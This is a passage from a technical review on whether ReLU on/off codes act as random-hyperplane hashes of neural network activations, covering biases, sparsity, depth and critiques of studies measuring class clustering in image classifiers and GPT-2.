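The formula θ/π assumes that the hyperplanes pass through the origin, favour no direction and are independent of one another. Real layers rarely meet all three conditions, and stacking layers also changes the angles between inputs. Some of these departures make the codes closer together than the inputs are, while others let a code carry class information that the angles lack, even without training.

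### Biases make length matter

A bias makes a neuron's gate depend on the length of its input as well as the direction. Suppose the weights are normal samples with mean zero and standard deviation 1, and each bias is a normal sample with standard deviation s. The preactivation of an input x is then the projection of a longer vector, (x, s), onto a random direction. The layer is therefore an ideal hash of the inputs with the number s appended to each of them, and two bits differ with probability

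(1/π) · arccos[(x·y + s²) / √((‖x‖² + s²)(‖y‖² + s²))].

The vectors (1, 0) and (10, 0) point the same way, so a layer without biases gives them identical codes. Adding biases has the same effect as adding a constant coordinate s to each input. With s = 3, the vectors become (1, 0, 3) and (10, 0, 3), which are 55 degrees apart, so about 30 per cent of the bits differ.

If s is much larger than the inputs, the lengthened vectors all point in nearly the same direction, and the angle between two of them is roughly ‖x − y‖/s, so the Hamming distance tracks Euclidean distance. *Causal Effect Estimation Using Random Hyperplane Tessellations* (Dalvi, Ashtekar and Honavar, 2024) uses a version from Dirksen and colleagues, with offsets spread evenly between −λ and λ. For large enough λ and enough bits, the distance between two inputs is close to √(2π)·λ times the fraction of bits that differ. With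 λ = 10, two inputs 5 units apart differ in about 20 per cent of their bits, whatever the angle between them. The paper uses such codes to match people who received a treatment with similar people who did not. It joins a code with offsets to one without to preserve both distance and angle.

Biases also make it possible to separate the concentric spheres, where the class depends only on length. Suppose the spheres have radii 1 and 3, and s = 1. The code of the zero vector consists of the signs of the biases. Points on the inner sphere differ from this code in 25 per cent of their bits on average, and points on the outer sphere in 40 per cent. With 1,000 neurons the random variation is about 1.5 percentage points, so the two groups hardly overlap. The Hamming distance from a fixed code is a weighted sum of bits plus a constant, so a linear probe can compute it and separate the spheres almost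 perfectly. This works even though the layer is untrained and the angles between the original inputs don't depend on length. An experimenter who compared the codes with those angles alone would wrongly conclude that the signs carry learned meaning. The comparison should also include Euclidean distances or the angles between the lengthened vectors.

Training sets both the weights and the biases of a real layer. Giryes and colleagues describe learning the biases as choosing the origin from which angles are measured. This description is exact only if all the hyperplanes meet at one point, which can then serve as the new origin. In the hand-worked example, the lines of neurons A and B cross at (1.5, 1.5), but C's line does not pass through that point, so no choice of origin removes all the biases.

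### Neurons that are mostly off

A bias also affects how often a neuron is on. Suppose every neuron in a layer is on for a share q of inputs. If two inputs are unrelated, a neuron is on for the first and off for the second with probability q(1 − q), and the reverse is equally likely. The codes therefore differ in a fraction 2q(1 − q) of their bits, which is 50 per cent at q = 0.5, 18 per cent at q = 0.1 and 2 per cent at q = 0.01. Applied to the 18 per cent, the ideal formula would put these unrelated inputs 32 degrees apart.

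Related inputs also get closer codes than they would under the ideal hash. For inputs of length 1 and random neurons that are each on for a tenth of all directions, a calculation with the normal distribution gives the expected share of bits that differ between two inputs. It is 9.4 per cent for inputs 40 degrees apart and 13.5 per cent for inputs 60 degrees apart, compared with 22.2 and 33.3 per cent for the ideal hash. The gap between the two pairs is therefore smaller in the sparse layer. The noise is smaller too, but it shrinks by less than the gap, so the sparse layer needs nearly four times as many neurons as the ideal hash to rank the two pairs equally reliably.

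Raw Hamming distances are not comparable between layers with different activity rates. Dividing by the distance expected for unrelated inputs puts them on a common scale. If the activity rate q varies between neurons, this expected distance is the average of 2q(1 − q) over the neurons. A neuron that is always on or always off adds nothing to it but still counts towards the length of the code.

Inputs can also differ in how many neurons they switch on. Suppose each input of one class switches on a random 5 per cent of the neurons, and each input of another class a random 30 per cent. Two inputs from the first class differ in 9.5 per cent of their bits, two from the second in 42 per cent, and one from each in 32 per cent. The average within-class distance, about 26 per cent, is below the between-class distance, so a simple score would indicate class clustering even though the classes differ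 only in how many neurons are on. An experimenter can check for this by trying to predict the class from that count alone.

### A mean shared by all activations

ReLU outputs are never negative, so the vectors that enter the next layer tend to point in broadly the same direction. Write each activation as c + z, where c is the mean over the dataset and z is the part that varies between inputs. Suppose that every z has length 1 and is perpendicular to c, and that c has length √3. Two inputs whose z vectors are at right angles then have activations only 41 degrees apart (a cosine of 3/4). If the z vectors are 60 degrees apart, the activations are 29 degrees apart. An ideal hash of the full activations gives codes that differ in 23 per cent of their bits for the first pair and 16 per cent for the second, compared with 50 and 33 per cent for a hash of the z vectors.

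Centring the data means subtracting the shared mean c from every activation before measuring angles. If z is the centred activation, a neuron with weights w and bias b has preactivation w·z + (w·c + b), so the mean adds a bias of w·c, which differs from neuron to neuron. The neuron's own bias b can cancel this term, which in effect centres the data for that neuron.

Activations should be centred before measuring how much class structure they contain. The uncentred cosine is a weak baseline, and the sign code may beat it only because the layer's biases have already removed the mean. Random hyperplanes used for comparison should also pass near the middle of the data if the layer's own hyperplanes do. The mean should come from the whole training set, because subtracting a separate mean for each class would use the labels. Predicting the codes that a particular layer produces requires leaving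 the mean and the biases alone, since the layer's hyperplanes act on the uncentred vectors.

### Correlated neurons carry fewer bits

Correlation between neurons leaves the expected Hamming distance unchanged, provided that each neuron on its own still behaves like a random hyperplane. What changes is the noise. Let r be the average correlation, over random draws of the layer, between one neuron separating two given inputs and another neuron separating them. The variance of the Hamming fraction is then that of an ideal code with only

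m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

bits. A layer of 1,000 neurons with r = 0.01 is as noisy as 91 independent ones, and however many neurons one adds, the effective number never exceeds 100. In the example with typical angles of 40 and 60 degrees, this lowers the chance that the same-class pair has the closer code from near certainty to about 95 per cent.

Duplicate hyperplanes are the extreme case of correlation. If a layer of 1,000 neurons has 100 copies of each of ten hyperplanes, it has at most 1,024 codes, and its normalized Hamming distances are all multiples of 0.1. The correlation can also be negative. Hyperplanes that are spread more evenly than they would be by chance can estimate angles with less noise than independent ones.

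Error bars computed by treating neurons as independent will therefore often be too narrow. Repeating the measurement on several networks trained from different random starts gives a better estimate of the real spread.

### Uneven weights and the learned metric

In an ideal hash, each weight vector is equally likely to point in any direction. Training can make a layer's weights large along some directions of its input and small along others. A simple model treats each neuron's weight vector w as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances of the individual weights, and the other entries describe how pairs of weights vary together.

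Such a w has the same distribution as Σ^(1/2)r, where r is a vector of independent standard normal samples and Σ^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix whose square is Σ. It follows that

w·x = (Σ^(1/2)r)·x = r·(Σ^(1/2)x).

The gate is therefore the ideal hash bit of the stretched input Σ^(1/2)x. The ideal formula applies to the stretched inputs without any change. The product of two of them is xᵀΣy, and their squared lengths are xᵀΣx and yᵀΣy, so the probability that a bit differs is

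(1/π) · arccos[xᵀΣy / √(xᵀΣx · yᵀΣy)].

When Σ is the identity matrix, this is θ/π again. Otherwise, the layer is a random hash of a learned metric, a measure of similarity that weights some input directions more than others.

In the example of brightness and shape, the ideal hash codes differed in 87 per cent of bits for the round inputs, (5, 1) and (−5, 1), and in only 13 per cent for the bright inputs, (5, 1) and (5, −1). Now suppose that training makes the weights on brightness typically a tenth as large as those on shape, so that their variances are 0.01 and 1. For the round pair, xᵀΣy is −0.25 + 1 = 0.75 and both squared lengths are 1.25, so the cosine is 0.6 and the codes differ in about 30 per cent of bits. For the bright pair, they differ in about 70 per cent. The codes now cluster by shape, although every hyperplane is still random and none lies exactly on the boundary between round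 and square.

The average over neurons of (w·x)(w·y) is xᵀΣy, so in a wide layer the angle between two preactivation vectors is almost the same as the angle in the formula. The preactivation angles are therefore enough to predict the Hamming distances. The training-level claim fails because Σ came from training, but the code-level claim still holds, as in the earlier case where training shrank brightness before the hash.

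Giryes and colleagues anticipated part of this. They observe that a random layer treats all directions alike, while training can select hyperplanes that treat angles between classes differently from angles within a class. They suggest viewing a deep network as metric learning in stages.

However, a trained layer's codes depend on more than the covariance. In a layer with two inputs, for example, half the neurons might respond only to the first input and half only to the second, with weights of random sign and equal typical size. The weights then have equal variance in every direction, so the formula reduces to θ/π, but all the hyperplanes lie along the two axes. Vectors at 10 and 80 degrees from the first axis get identical codes, though the formula predicts that 39 per cent of their bits will differ. Vectors at 80 and 100 degrees are on opposite sides of an axis, so they differ in half their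 bits, but the formula predicts 11 per cent.

The angles between the preactivations in this layer are still 70 and 20 degrees, so the codes group these inputs in a way that the angles do not. If training had placed the hyperplanes on a class boundary this way, the code-level claim would be false. A random layer with the same covariance as the trained one is a natural control, because it keeps the learned stretch and discards any finer placement of the hyperplanes.

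### How depth changes the angles

The layers below a code also affect the angles it records. Consider a very wide layer with random normal weights and no biases, followed by a ReLU. For two inputs of length 1 at an angle θ, the average product of a neuron's two outputs is (sin θ + (π − θ)cos θ)/(2π). The average square of one output is 1/2, because the ReLU removes half of a symmetric distribution. Dividing the first by the second gives the cosine of the new angle:

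cos θ′ = cos θ + (sin θ − θ cos θ)/π.

Jakub and Nica give an equivalent form in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2023) and trace the average product to Cho and Saul. Applying the formula repeatedly gives the following angles.

| Angle between inputs | After one layer | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40° | 37° | 34° | 32° |
| 60° | 52° | 47° | 42° |
| 90° | 71° | 60° | 53° |

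At infinite width, any number of layers preserves the order of the angles between pairs, but the differences between those angles shrink. A gap of 20 degrees between same-class and different-class pairs falls to about 10.5 degrees after three layers, and ranking the pairs as reliably as before then takes about three times as many neurons in the next layer. Clustering can therefore be weak deep in an untrained network even when the original order of angles is almost intact. A trained network might appear to cluster better partly because training has reversed this shrinkage.

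The shared mean again causes part of the contraction. Two perpendicular inputs produce outputs whose cosine is 1/π, or about 0.32, entirely because both sets of outputs have a positive average. If the inputs are spread evenly around the origin, subtracting the mean from the outputs restores the right angle. For inputs 60 degrees apart, the outputs are about 65 degrees apart with centring and 52 without it.

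Random biases further reduce the angles between a layer's outputs but help preserve Euclidean distance. *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* (2021) gives the expected product of two outputs when the biases are drawn uniformly between −λ and λ. For perpendicular inputs of length 1 and λ = 3, the resulting angle is about 39 degrees, compared with 71 degrees without biases. With outputs scaled so that very close inputs keep their distance, the squared distance between the perpendicular inputs falls from 2 to 1.75 with these biases and to 1.36 without them. The biases add a large common component to every output, which reduces the angles at the origin but cancels when one output is subtracted from another.

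In a network of finite width, the angle after each layer also depends on which weights the network happened to draw. For small angles, Jakub and Nica derive the approximation

ln sin²θ′ ≈ ln sin²θ − 2θ/(3π) − 2/n,

where n is the width, and find that the left side varies between networks with a variance of about 8/n per layer. The infinite-width formula makes the angle fall in proportion to one over the depth. The additional 2/n makes it fall exponentially once the depth is comparable to the width.

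To test this, Jakub and Nica fed two inputs about 6 degrees apart into 5,000 random networks of width 256. After 30 layers, a statistical test could not distinguish the simulated angles from their predicted distribution. Under their approximation, the typical angle at that depth is about 3.8 degrees, compared with 4.3 at infinite width. The angle varies between networks by much more than that difference, and about a third of networks should fall outside 2.3 to 6.1 degrees. In a narrow, deep network, a pair of inputs that starts slightly closer together than another pair could therefore end up farther apart. A comparison with a single untrained twin may also reflect an unusual draw of random weights.

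Jakub and Nica also trained 45 architectures ten times on each of three image datasets, with a single pass through the data each time. Networks with smaller predicted angles before training tended to have lower test accuracy afterwards. Architecture alone can affect how easily a network learns to tell inputs apart, although one pass is very little training.

Giryes and colleagues checked the angle map on a trained 19-layer image classifier. They sorted 30,000 pairs of images by the angle between their pixel vectors, then measured the angles after eight and sixteen layers. For pairs that started less than 45 degrees apart, they expected each layer to multiply the angle by about 0.95, which gives 0.66 after eight layers and 0.44 after sixteen. The observed ratios were centred very close to these values, and large angles did not fall below angles that had started much smaller.

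This partly supports the training-level claim, since a trained network moved typical pairs roughly as a random one would. But randomly chosen photographs from a thousand-class dataset almost always belong to different classes, so the result doesn't show whether the network treats same-class pairs differently. Class clustering depends on those pairs.

### Which distances shrink most

The angle map is Theorem 4 in the work of Giryes and colleagues. Their Theorem 3 concerned the Euclidean distance between ReLU outputs, and it contained an error that reversed its meaning. Writing ψ for (sin θ − θ cos θ)/π, the theorem put the squared distance between the outputs for x and y close to

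½‖x − y‖² + ‖x‖‖y‖ψ.

Since ψ grows from 0 to 1 as the angle grows from 0 to 180 degrees, this formula shrinks the distance between close pairs by the largest proportion. Giryes and colleagues concluded that if classes are separated by large angles, even a random network pulls points of the same class together more strongly than points of different classes. That would have made random layers useful classifiers on their own, and it would have given the training-level claim a mechanism for strengthening class structure with depth.

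Gulcu and Güngör (2019), in *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"*, found that the sign before the last term is wrong. The correct expression is

½‖x − y‖² − ‖x‖‖y‖ψ,

so it is the distances at large angles that shrink most.

Two perpendicular unit vectors are enough to check this. With weights scaled as in the theorem, each output has an expected squared length of 1/2. Their expected inner product is 1/(2π), because the two preactivations are independent and a ReLU applied to a standard normal sample averages 1/√(2π). So the expected squared distance is 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/(2π) = 1 − 1/π, or about 0.68. The corrected formula gives this value, while the original gives 1 + 1/π, or about 1.32.

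The squared distance between the inputs was 2, so the layer keeps 34 per cent of it. The layer keeps almost 50 per cent for nearly parallel vectors of equal length, and 25 per cent for opposite vectors. Under the original bounds, it kept between half and all of the squared distance. Gulcu and Güngör therefore replace those bounds with a quarter and a half.

The sign error in Theorem 3 does not affect Theorem 4, because Giryes and colleagues derive Theorem 4 in their published proof from an equation in which ψ has the correct sign. They call this equation equivalent to Theorem 3, although the sign of ψ differs between the two. Theorem 4 agrees with Jakub and Nica's formula and with the corrected distances, where one layer reduces a 90-degree angle by about a fifth and a 40-degree angle by only 8 per cent.

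In *Correction*, Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2020) accept that one formula in their original paper was mistaken and argue that the error affects only one of the paper's claims. That claim was important to the idea that random networks treat classes differently. For inputs of equal length, pairs that start closer together still remain closer than other pairs, so the layer preserves existing class clustering but does not amplify it. Theorem 1, on sign codes, is unaffected because its proof never uses the distances between ReLU outputs.

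## Observations: class structure in the codes of trained networks

Researchers have had to measure how the codes of trained networks behave, because the theory does not settle it. Most of the measurements are of image classifiers and date from 2014 to 2022, and a few newer ones are of language models.

### Reading the class from the code

Srivastava and colleagues trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers on MNIST and took the 1,000-bit code of its last hidden layer for each of the 10,000 test images. They plotted the codes with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points to two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close. The plot has ten distinct clusters, one for each digit. Some misclassified images, such as 4s classified as 9s, lie in the cluster of the wrong digit.

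A k-nearest-neighbours classifier that used only the codes made 158 errors on the test images, while the network itself made 161. The classifier gives a new input the most common class among the k stored inputs with the closest codes.

The networks used for colour photographs were maxout networks, whose neurons are arranged in small groups, each of which passes on only its largest preactivation. The code records which neuron that was in each group. In a group of two, this depends on the sign of the difference between two weighted sums. That difference is itself a weighted sum, so the bit still indicates which side of a hyperplane the input is on.

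He and colleagues used codes that cover every layer of a network. On MNIST, k-nearest neighbours classified 98.6 to 99.5 per cent of images correctly from the codes of five convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10 they used logistic regression, a linear probe that outputs class probabilities. The table gives test errors from both studies. For ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand classes, an error means the right class is not among the five best guesses.

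| Study | Data and network | Classifier on the codes | Network's error | Error from the codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | MNIST, ReLU | Nearest neighbours | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Srivastava and colleagues | CIFAR-10, maxout | Nearest neighbours | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Srivastava and colleagues | CIFAR-100, maxout | Nearest neighbours | 34.5% | 43.6% |
| Srivastava and colleagues | ImageNet, convolutional | Nearest neighbours | 13.5% | 20.4% |
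| He and colleagues | CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | Logistic regression | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| He and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | Logistic regression | 9.6% | 11.0% |

The geometry of any accurate classifier should lead to high scores like these. The network's outputs are weighted sums of its last hidden activations. If it makes few errors, training has arranged those activations so that weighted sums can separate the classes, and activations of one class will usually point in similar directions. Any hash that preserves those directions will also group the classes. Both the code-level claim and the semantic reading therefore predict high scores from late layers. The scores are more relevant to the training-level claim, but they support it only if the codes of untrained networks score lower.

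A linear probe on VGG-19's codes was 0.8 points more accurate than the network itself. A linear probe can do better on a hash than on the vectors behind it, so this is not good evidence that the signs hold extra information. The codes are also extremely long. Counting neurons in the standard ResNet-20 design, which He and colleagues also tested, gives about 188,000 bits per image. These bits include the on/off states of neurons in the late layers, so the probe has access to almost everything the network had computed by the end.

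Srivastava and colleagues argue that their codes are "not just results of a thresholding trick" and arise because training assigns similar examples to similar subnetworks. In their own comparison, however, nearest neighbours had a higher error on the codes than on the preactivations, at 11.4 against 10.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 43.6 against 41.4 per cent on CIFAR-100. If the codes grouped images by class in a way that the preactivations did not, we would expect them to give a lower error at least sometimes. A slightly noisy hash would produce the small increase in error seen here.

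Srivastava and colleagues also compared the ImageNet codes with DiffHash, a method that learns its hyperplanes from pairs of images marked as same-class or different-class. Both started from the same trained network. At retrieving images of the same class, DiffHash scored 61.0 out of 100 on the top five results, and the network's own code scored 58.3. So the network's gates worked almost as well as hyperplanes fitted to the labels. They attribute the small gap to the activations, which they say were already so discriminative that a learned hash had little room to improve on them. If so, a random hash of the same activations might also have scored close to DiffHash.

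Forming one compact cluster per class is a stronger requirement than having nearest neighbours of the same class. He and colleagues used k-means to divide the codes into as many clusters as there are classes, and used the labels only to name the clusters. This classified at least 98.3 per cent of images correctly for four of the five MNIST networks. For the fifth, a DenseNet, it classified 69.9 per cent correctly, although nearest neighbours reached 98.6 per cent on the same codes. Each image's closest codes almost always belonged to its own digit, but the digits did not form ten compact clusters, so "class clustering" can mean different things depending on the score used.

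### How much the length of the code matters

He and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, varying the width from 3 to 100 neurons. The narrowest networks had a redundancy ratio of nearly 1 and accuracies of about 25 per cent. As the width grew, redundancy fell to almost zero, and accuracy rose to about 70 per cent for k-means and above 90 per cent for the other two classifiers.

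The small number of possible codes explains most of the results for the narrowest networks. Three neurons allow at most eight codes, so 10,000 test images must have a redundancy ratio of at least 0.999, whatever the network has learned. A classifier that assigns one digit to each code can predict at most eight of the ten digits. The 25 per cent accuracy is for very narrow trained networks, not untrained ones.

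On CIFAR-10, the networks had five hidden layers, so even the narrowest, with 10 neurons per layer, produced 50-bit codes. At that width, redundancy on the training images was only about 0.1, and accuracy was between 32 and 45 per cent. With the widest networks, nearest neighbours and logistic regression reached about 50 per cent, similar to the networks' own accuracy. Widening the code from 50 to 1,000 bits thus improved accuracy fairly little when the underlying network was a weak classifier.

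### Codes before and during training

Srivastava and colleagues plotted codes from untrained networks. They saw no discernible structure in the last hidden layer of the untrained MNIST network, but they did see some structure in the first hidden layer of an untrained network. After training, the earlier layers also showed clusters, though these were looser than those in the last layer.

A random-hyperplane hash of the pixels should produce structure like that in the untrained first layer. The lack of structure two layers later is harder to explain. Two ideal random layers shrink angles of 40 and 60 degrees only to 34 and 47. With 1,000 bits, the remaining gap is almost four standard deviations, so an ideal untrained network would rank such pairs correctly nearly every time. Perhaps the average gap between same-digit and different-digit angles is much less than 20 degrees, or perhaps the initial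 biases were large enough to outweigh the inputs. If the biases were that large, the untrained layer was a worse hash than the ideal one, and comparing the two drawings exaggerates what training added.

The codes changed most at the start of training. Srivastava and colleagues counted how often a neuron switched on or off for the same image between successive passes through the training set. The average began at about 20 per cent of images and fell below 5 per cent after roughly three passes. In an ideal hash, vectors 36 degrees apart differ in a fifth of their bits, so the early change was large. The changes did not necessarily all help sort the images by class, because moving the weights for any reason flips bits.

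Another of their experiments links the codes more closely to what the network learned. They trained five networks with and without dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training to improve accuracy on new data. When they stopped training the dropout networks at the same validation error as the others, the two sets of codes classified about equally well. As further training lowered the dropout networks' validation error, their codes improved too. The inputs and the architecture stayed the same, so they cannot account for the improvement.

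He and colleagues describe the class accuracy of an untrained network's codes as poor, but they give no figure for it, and their accuracy measurements during training start after the first pass through the data. They also report no baseline from raw pixels or a random hash. They explain the poor accuracy by saying that a randomly initialised network may give completely different outputs to inputs in neighbouring regions. This explanation is weak, because a ReLU network's output is continuous and so changes only slightly across a boundary between regions, even before training. A nearest-neighbour classifier on the codes also ignores the network's outputs.

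Code length is another possible explanation, since the MNIST networks in this experiment had only 40, 50 or 60 neurons. Suppose a 50-bit random hash encodes 60,000 stored images, 6,000 of each digit, and the distances from their codes to a new image's code are independent. If every image of the same digit is 40 degrees from the new one and every other image is 60 degrees away, we expect about 2.4 same-digit images within two bits and only 0.03 others. The closest code would almost always belong to an image of the right digit.

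If the typical angles are instead 50 degrees between images of the same digit and 55 degrees between images of different digits, we expect 0.7 same-digit images within three bits and 1.3 others. The nearest neighbour would be right only about a third of the time, because nine times as many images of other digits could match by chance. A 500-bit code would raise this to more than 95 per cent. Short codes can therefore make a random hash look poor when the angles contain class structure, but only if that structure is weak. Neither case settles how an untrained network of this width should perform, because the angles between real digits vary widely and the smallest angles matter more than the typical ones.

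When He et al. gave random labels to 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the MNIST training images, the codes still sorted by digit, though somewhat less well. They take this to suggest that the structure of the inputs can drive how the codes are organised, which would favour the training-level claim. However, at least 70 per cent of the labels were correct, so the networks could still learn the digits. Training networks on entirely random labels would be a better test.

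### Layer by layer

Class structure that grows with depth is harder to attribute to the inputs. He et al. trained networks with five hidden layers of 40 neurons on CIFAR-10 and examined each layer's code separately. The first layer gave almost every image its own code, but the classifiers did relatively poorly on these codes. In higher layers, more images shared codes and all three classifiers improved. They did about as well with the last layer's code alone as with the whole network's code. Adding layers to the code raised accuracy steadily when starting from the first layer and moving up, but not when starting from the last and moving down.

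An ideal random network would also produce more shared codes with depth, because its layers shrink all the angles between inputs. But the differences between those angles shrink too, so nearest-neighbour classification should become less accurate on its later codes, whereas it became more accurate on those of the trained networks.

This is probably the study's best evidence against the training-level claim, at least for the later layers. Logistic regression would have been less convincing, since a random layer can sometimes make classes linearly separable when they weren't before. The evidence doesn't bear on the code-level claim, because each layer's gates may only reflect angles that training has changed.

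### Random points that share codes

He and colleagues also tested networks trained on MNIST on random points from the unit ball, the set of all vectors of length at most 1. Networks with 40 to 60 neurons gave almost every real digit image a distinct code. On the random points, the redundancy ratio was above 0.8.

An ideal hash should give no shared 40-bit codes among 10,000 random points in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image. These points are nearly at right angles to one another, so each of the 50 million pairs has about a 1 in a trillion chance of sharing a code.

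He et al. propose that training shrinks linear regions near the data and leaves distant ones mostly unchanged. To support this, they measured how far one can travel through a region in a random direction. The distances tended to be shorter for regions containing digits than for those containing random points.

A simpler hypothesis, which the experiment does not test, is that the biases determine most of the bits for the random points. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an MNIST image has a length of about 9, while the random points have a length of at most 1. Because the ball they are drawn from has many dimensions, the random points also vary little along any single direction, with a standard deviation of 1/28, or about 0.036. A hyperplane 0.073 from the origin therefore has 98 per cent of them on one side.

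That would be enough to produce the result. If each of 50 neurons has such a hyperplane and the neurons act independently, 10,000 random points fall into about 1,800 regions, a redundancy ratio of 0.82. The same small offset hardly affects an image of length 9, since a neuron with random weights would still divide images of that length about 41 to 59. The random points would share codes because they are all close to the origin, not because they lack meaning.

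Scaling the random points to length 9 would be an easy test of this hypothesis. If the biases are responsible, the redundancy should fall to almost zero. If it stays high, the trained weights must be insensitive to most of the directions in which random points vary, which would be a more interesting finding about learning.

### Boundaries per unit of distance

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) propose linear regions as the basic units for describing a network. They argue that if a network uses these regions to distinguish meanings, it should learn to place more boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class.

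They corrected for distance, because more boundaries are expected between images that are farther apart. For pairs of images, they computed the codes formed by all the gates from a given layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, to its output. They then divided the Hamming distance between the two codes by the Euclidean distance between the images' activations at that layer to get a boundary density. In the trained network, this density was lower within classes than between them. The difference was small but consistent (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶), and it grew in layers closer to the output. An untrained network did not show this difference.

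Dividing by Euclidean distance does not fully remove the effect of geometry, however. An ideal hash has a Hamming fraction proportional to the angle θ. The straight-line distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 sin(θ/2), which grows more slowly than the angle. The expected boundary density is therefore

(θ/π) / (2 sin(θ/2)),

which increases with θ. It is 0.325 at 40 degrees and 0.333 at 60 degrees, a difference of 2.6 per cent. If images of the same class are 40 degrees apart and images of different classes 60 degrees apart, random hyperplanes will produce a higher boundary density between classes without any learning at all.

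The other two observations could have the same source. If training separates the classes in later layers, and the typical angles become, say, 30 and 80 degrees, the same formula gives a difference of 7.4 per cent. The difference would then grow towards the output, as Black and colleagues found. In an untrained network, three ideal random layers would reduce angles of 40 and 60 degrees to 32 and 42, and the predicted difference would fall to about 1 per cent.

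The untrained network was also unusual because different images produced the same output. Black and colleagues, who report this, suspect a quirk of their version of InceptionV1, perhaps in how it normalises activations. When activations converge like this, hardly any class differences may remain for the boundaries to follow, so a missing gap in this network is weak evidence about untrained networks in general.

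None of this shows that random geometry explains the whole effect in the trained network. A tiny p-value only means that the gap is not zero. Testing whether the gap is larger than random geometry predicts would require the measured angles between activations. The lengths of the activations also matter, because doubling the length of both vectors leaves an ideal hash's bits unchanged but doubles the distance between the vectors, which halves the density.

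Even a gap much larger than 2.6 per cent would not refute the code-level claim, because the codes span several layers while the distance in the denominator comes only from the first. If the intermediate layers move images of different classes farther apart, later gates will differ more often between those images. This raises the Hamming distance but not the denominator, even if each layer acts as an ordinary hash of its own input. To test the claim, the calculation would have to compare each layer's gates with the angles between that layer's input vectors.

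Black and colleagues also moved along an arc from one activation to another and tracked the density on the way. An ideal hash crosses boundaries at a constant rate along such a path between vectors of equal length, so a peak would be evidence that the network's codes differ from an ideal hash. In one early layer, they found the highest density in the middle, where the network's prediction passed through several other classes, though they call the trend relatively weak. In averages over 200 paths for each layer, early layers again had a rise about halfway, while in later layers the density declined and the curve flattened. They suggest that the halfway rise occurs because the path leaves the region where real activations lie. If so, the rise reflects unusual inputs rather than class boundaries.

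In a further experiment, the researchers stretched or shrank a single activation. The boundaries were densest about halfway between the activation and the origin, and became sparser as the activation grew. They had expected many boundaries wherever the predicted class changed, but the class still changed at large scales, where boundaries were sparse. The peak also appeared for directions made of random noise. Without biases, changing a vector's length would cross no boundaries, so the peak reflects the biases set by training and has no obvious connection with meaning.

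### Codes in language models

In the same study, Black and colleagues grouped GPT-2 Small's tokens, which are words or pieces of words, by the Hamming distance between their codes. In early layers, one cluster contained "http" and "https". In later layers, separate clusters contained references to figures and tables in scientific papers, spans of time, and terms for groups of patients in medical trials. The researchers call it "mildly surprising" that such groups survive when the codes discard magnitudes.

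Their explanation is that a code confines the activation to a small region, because each bit rules out one side of a hyperplane. The theory of random hyperplanes supports this and makes the result even less surprising. Some of these clusters come from three layers of GPT-2 Small, which have 9,216 neurons in the relevant blocks. A random hash of that length would estimate angles to within about a degree. Clusters of continuous activations also looked meaningful in the same model, so their survival in the codes is expected if the code-level claim is right.

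Black and colleagues extracted 64 directions from the continuous activations of one layer and checked which tokens pointed most strongly along each. The directions were largely specific to one meaning and corresponded to clusters they had found from the codes. This supports the interpretation above, since the bits and the continuous directions seem to pick out much the same groups.

How much training contributed depends on the cluster. GPT-2 starts by looking up a vector for each token, so two occurrences of a decimal point begin with the same vector and would probably get similar codes in an untrained model too. But the vectors of different words for patients are random and nearly at right angles before training, so only training can bring them closer together. These clusters are evidence against the training-level claim but not against the code-level claim. They are also selected examples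 that the researchers labelled by eye, and one label, for words followed by commas, has a question mark.

Selected examples are risky evidence because high-dimensional spaces contain a lot of structure by chance. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* cites a case involving a different kind of polytope, one formed by a language model's vectors for related concepts. Golechha and colleagues (2025) showed that these polytopes, and the right angles that accompanied them, also appear for random sets of unrelated concepts.

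Balogh's 2026 study of GPT-2 Small reports that seven neurons in the last layer are on for most tokens, and that an eighth, neuron 2123, tends to be on when they are off. Neuron 2123 is on for 94.7 per cent of tokens when all seven are off and 0.5 per cent when all seven are on. The pattern persists when Balogh varies the threshold for "on" from 0.01 to 1.

Balogh reports that neuron 2123 is 93 to 98 per cent mutually exclusive with each of the seven, meaning that only one of the two neurons is on for that share of the tokens where at least one is on. These figures are high mostly because neuron 2123 is rarely on. It is on for 11.3 per cent of tokens, and one of its partners is on for 78.3 per cent. If these two neurons were independent, they would be 89 per cent exclusive, compared with the 95.7 per cent that Balogh observed. They are still on together 59 per cent less often than they would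 be by chance.

As a control for the larger pattern, Balogh drew 1,000 random sets of seven frequently active neurons and one rarely active neuron. In these sets, the eighth neuron's activity varied with that of the other seven by at most 53.5 percentage points, compared with 94.3 in the original set. A second control used an untrained GPT-2 Small, in which neuron 2123 was on for about 78 per cent of tokens regardless of the other seven neurons' activity.

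Neither control repeats the search that selected the eight neurons. Balogh chose them from 3,072 because their activity changed most between tokens that the layer treats almost linearly and tokens that it does not. Neurons that switch on and neurons that switch off for the same tokens will seem to oppose each other. Neuron 2123 has no special significance in the untrained model, so a fair comparison would search that model for its own most opposed neurons. The 40-point gap suggests that a random layer would still fail to match the trained one, but the controls overstate the difference by an unknown amount.

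Balogh also tested whether the bits suffice to predict which tokens need nonlinear processing. Predictions from binary features were correct 79.2 per cent of the time, and those from continuous features 78.8 per cent. Continuous features were better at predicting the size of the layer's correction, explaining 36 per cent of the variance compared with 22 per cent for binary features. One would expect both results if the signs preserve directions and discard most of the information about magnitude.

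## Controlled comparisons: the signs against the activations they come from

A high clustering score is hard to interpret without knowing what a random hash of the same activations would score. A direct test of the code-level claim is to keep the activations, replace the layer's own hyperplanes with random ones, and compare the codes. The replacement has to preserve some set of angles, and a layer has several such sets because there are vectors both before and after its weights.

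| Control | Angles it preserves | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Random hash of the layer's inputs | Between the vectors entering the layer | Everything in the layer's weights |
| Random weights with the trained covariance | Between those vectors after the learned stretch | Any finer placement of the hyperplanes |
| Random rotation of the preactivations | Between the preactivation vectors | The neuron basis |
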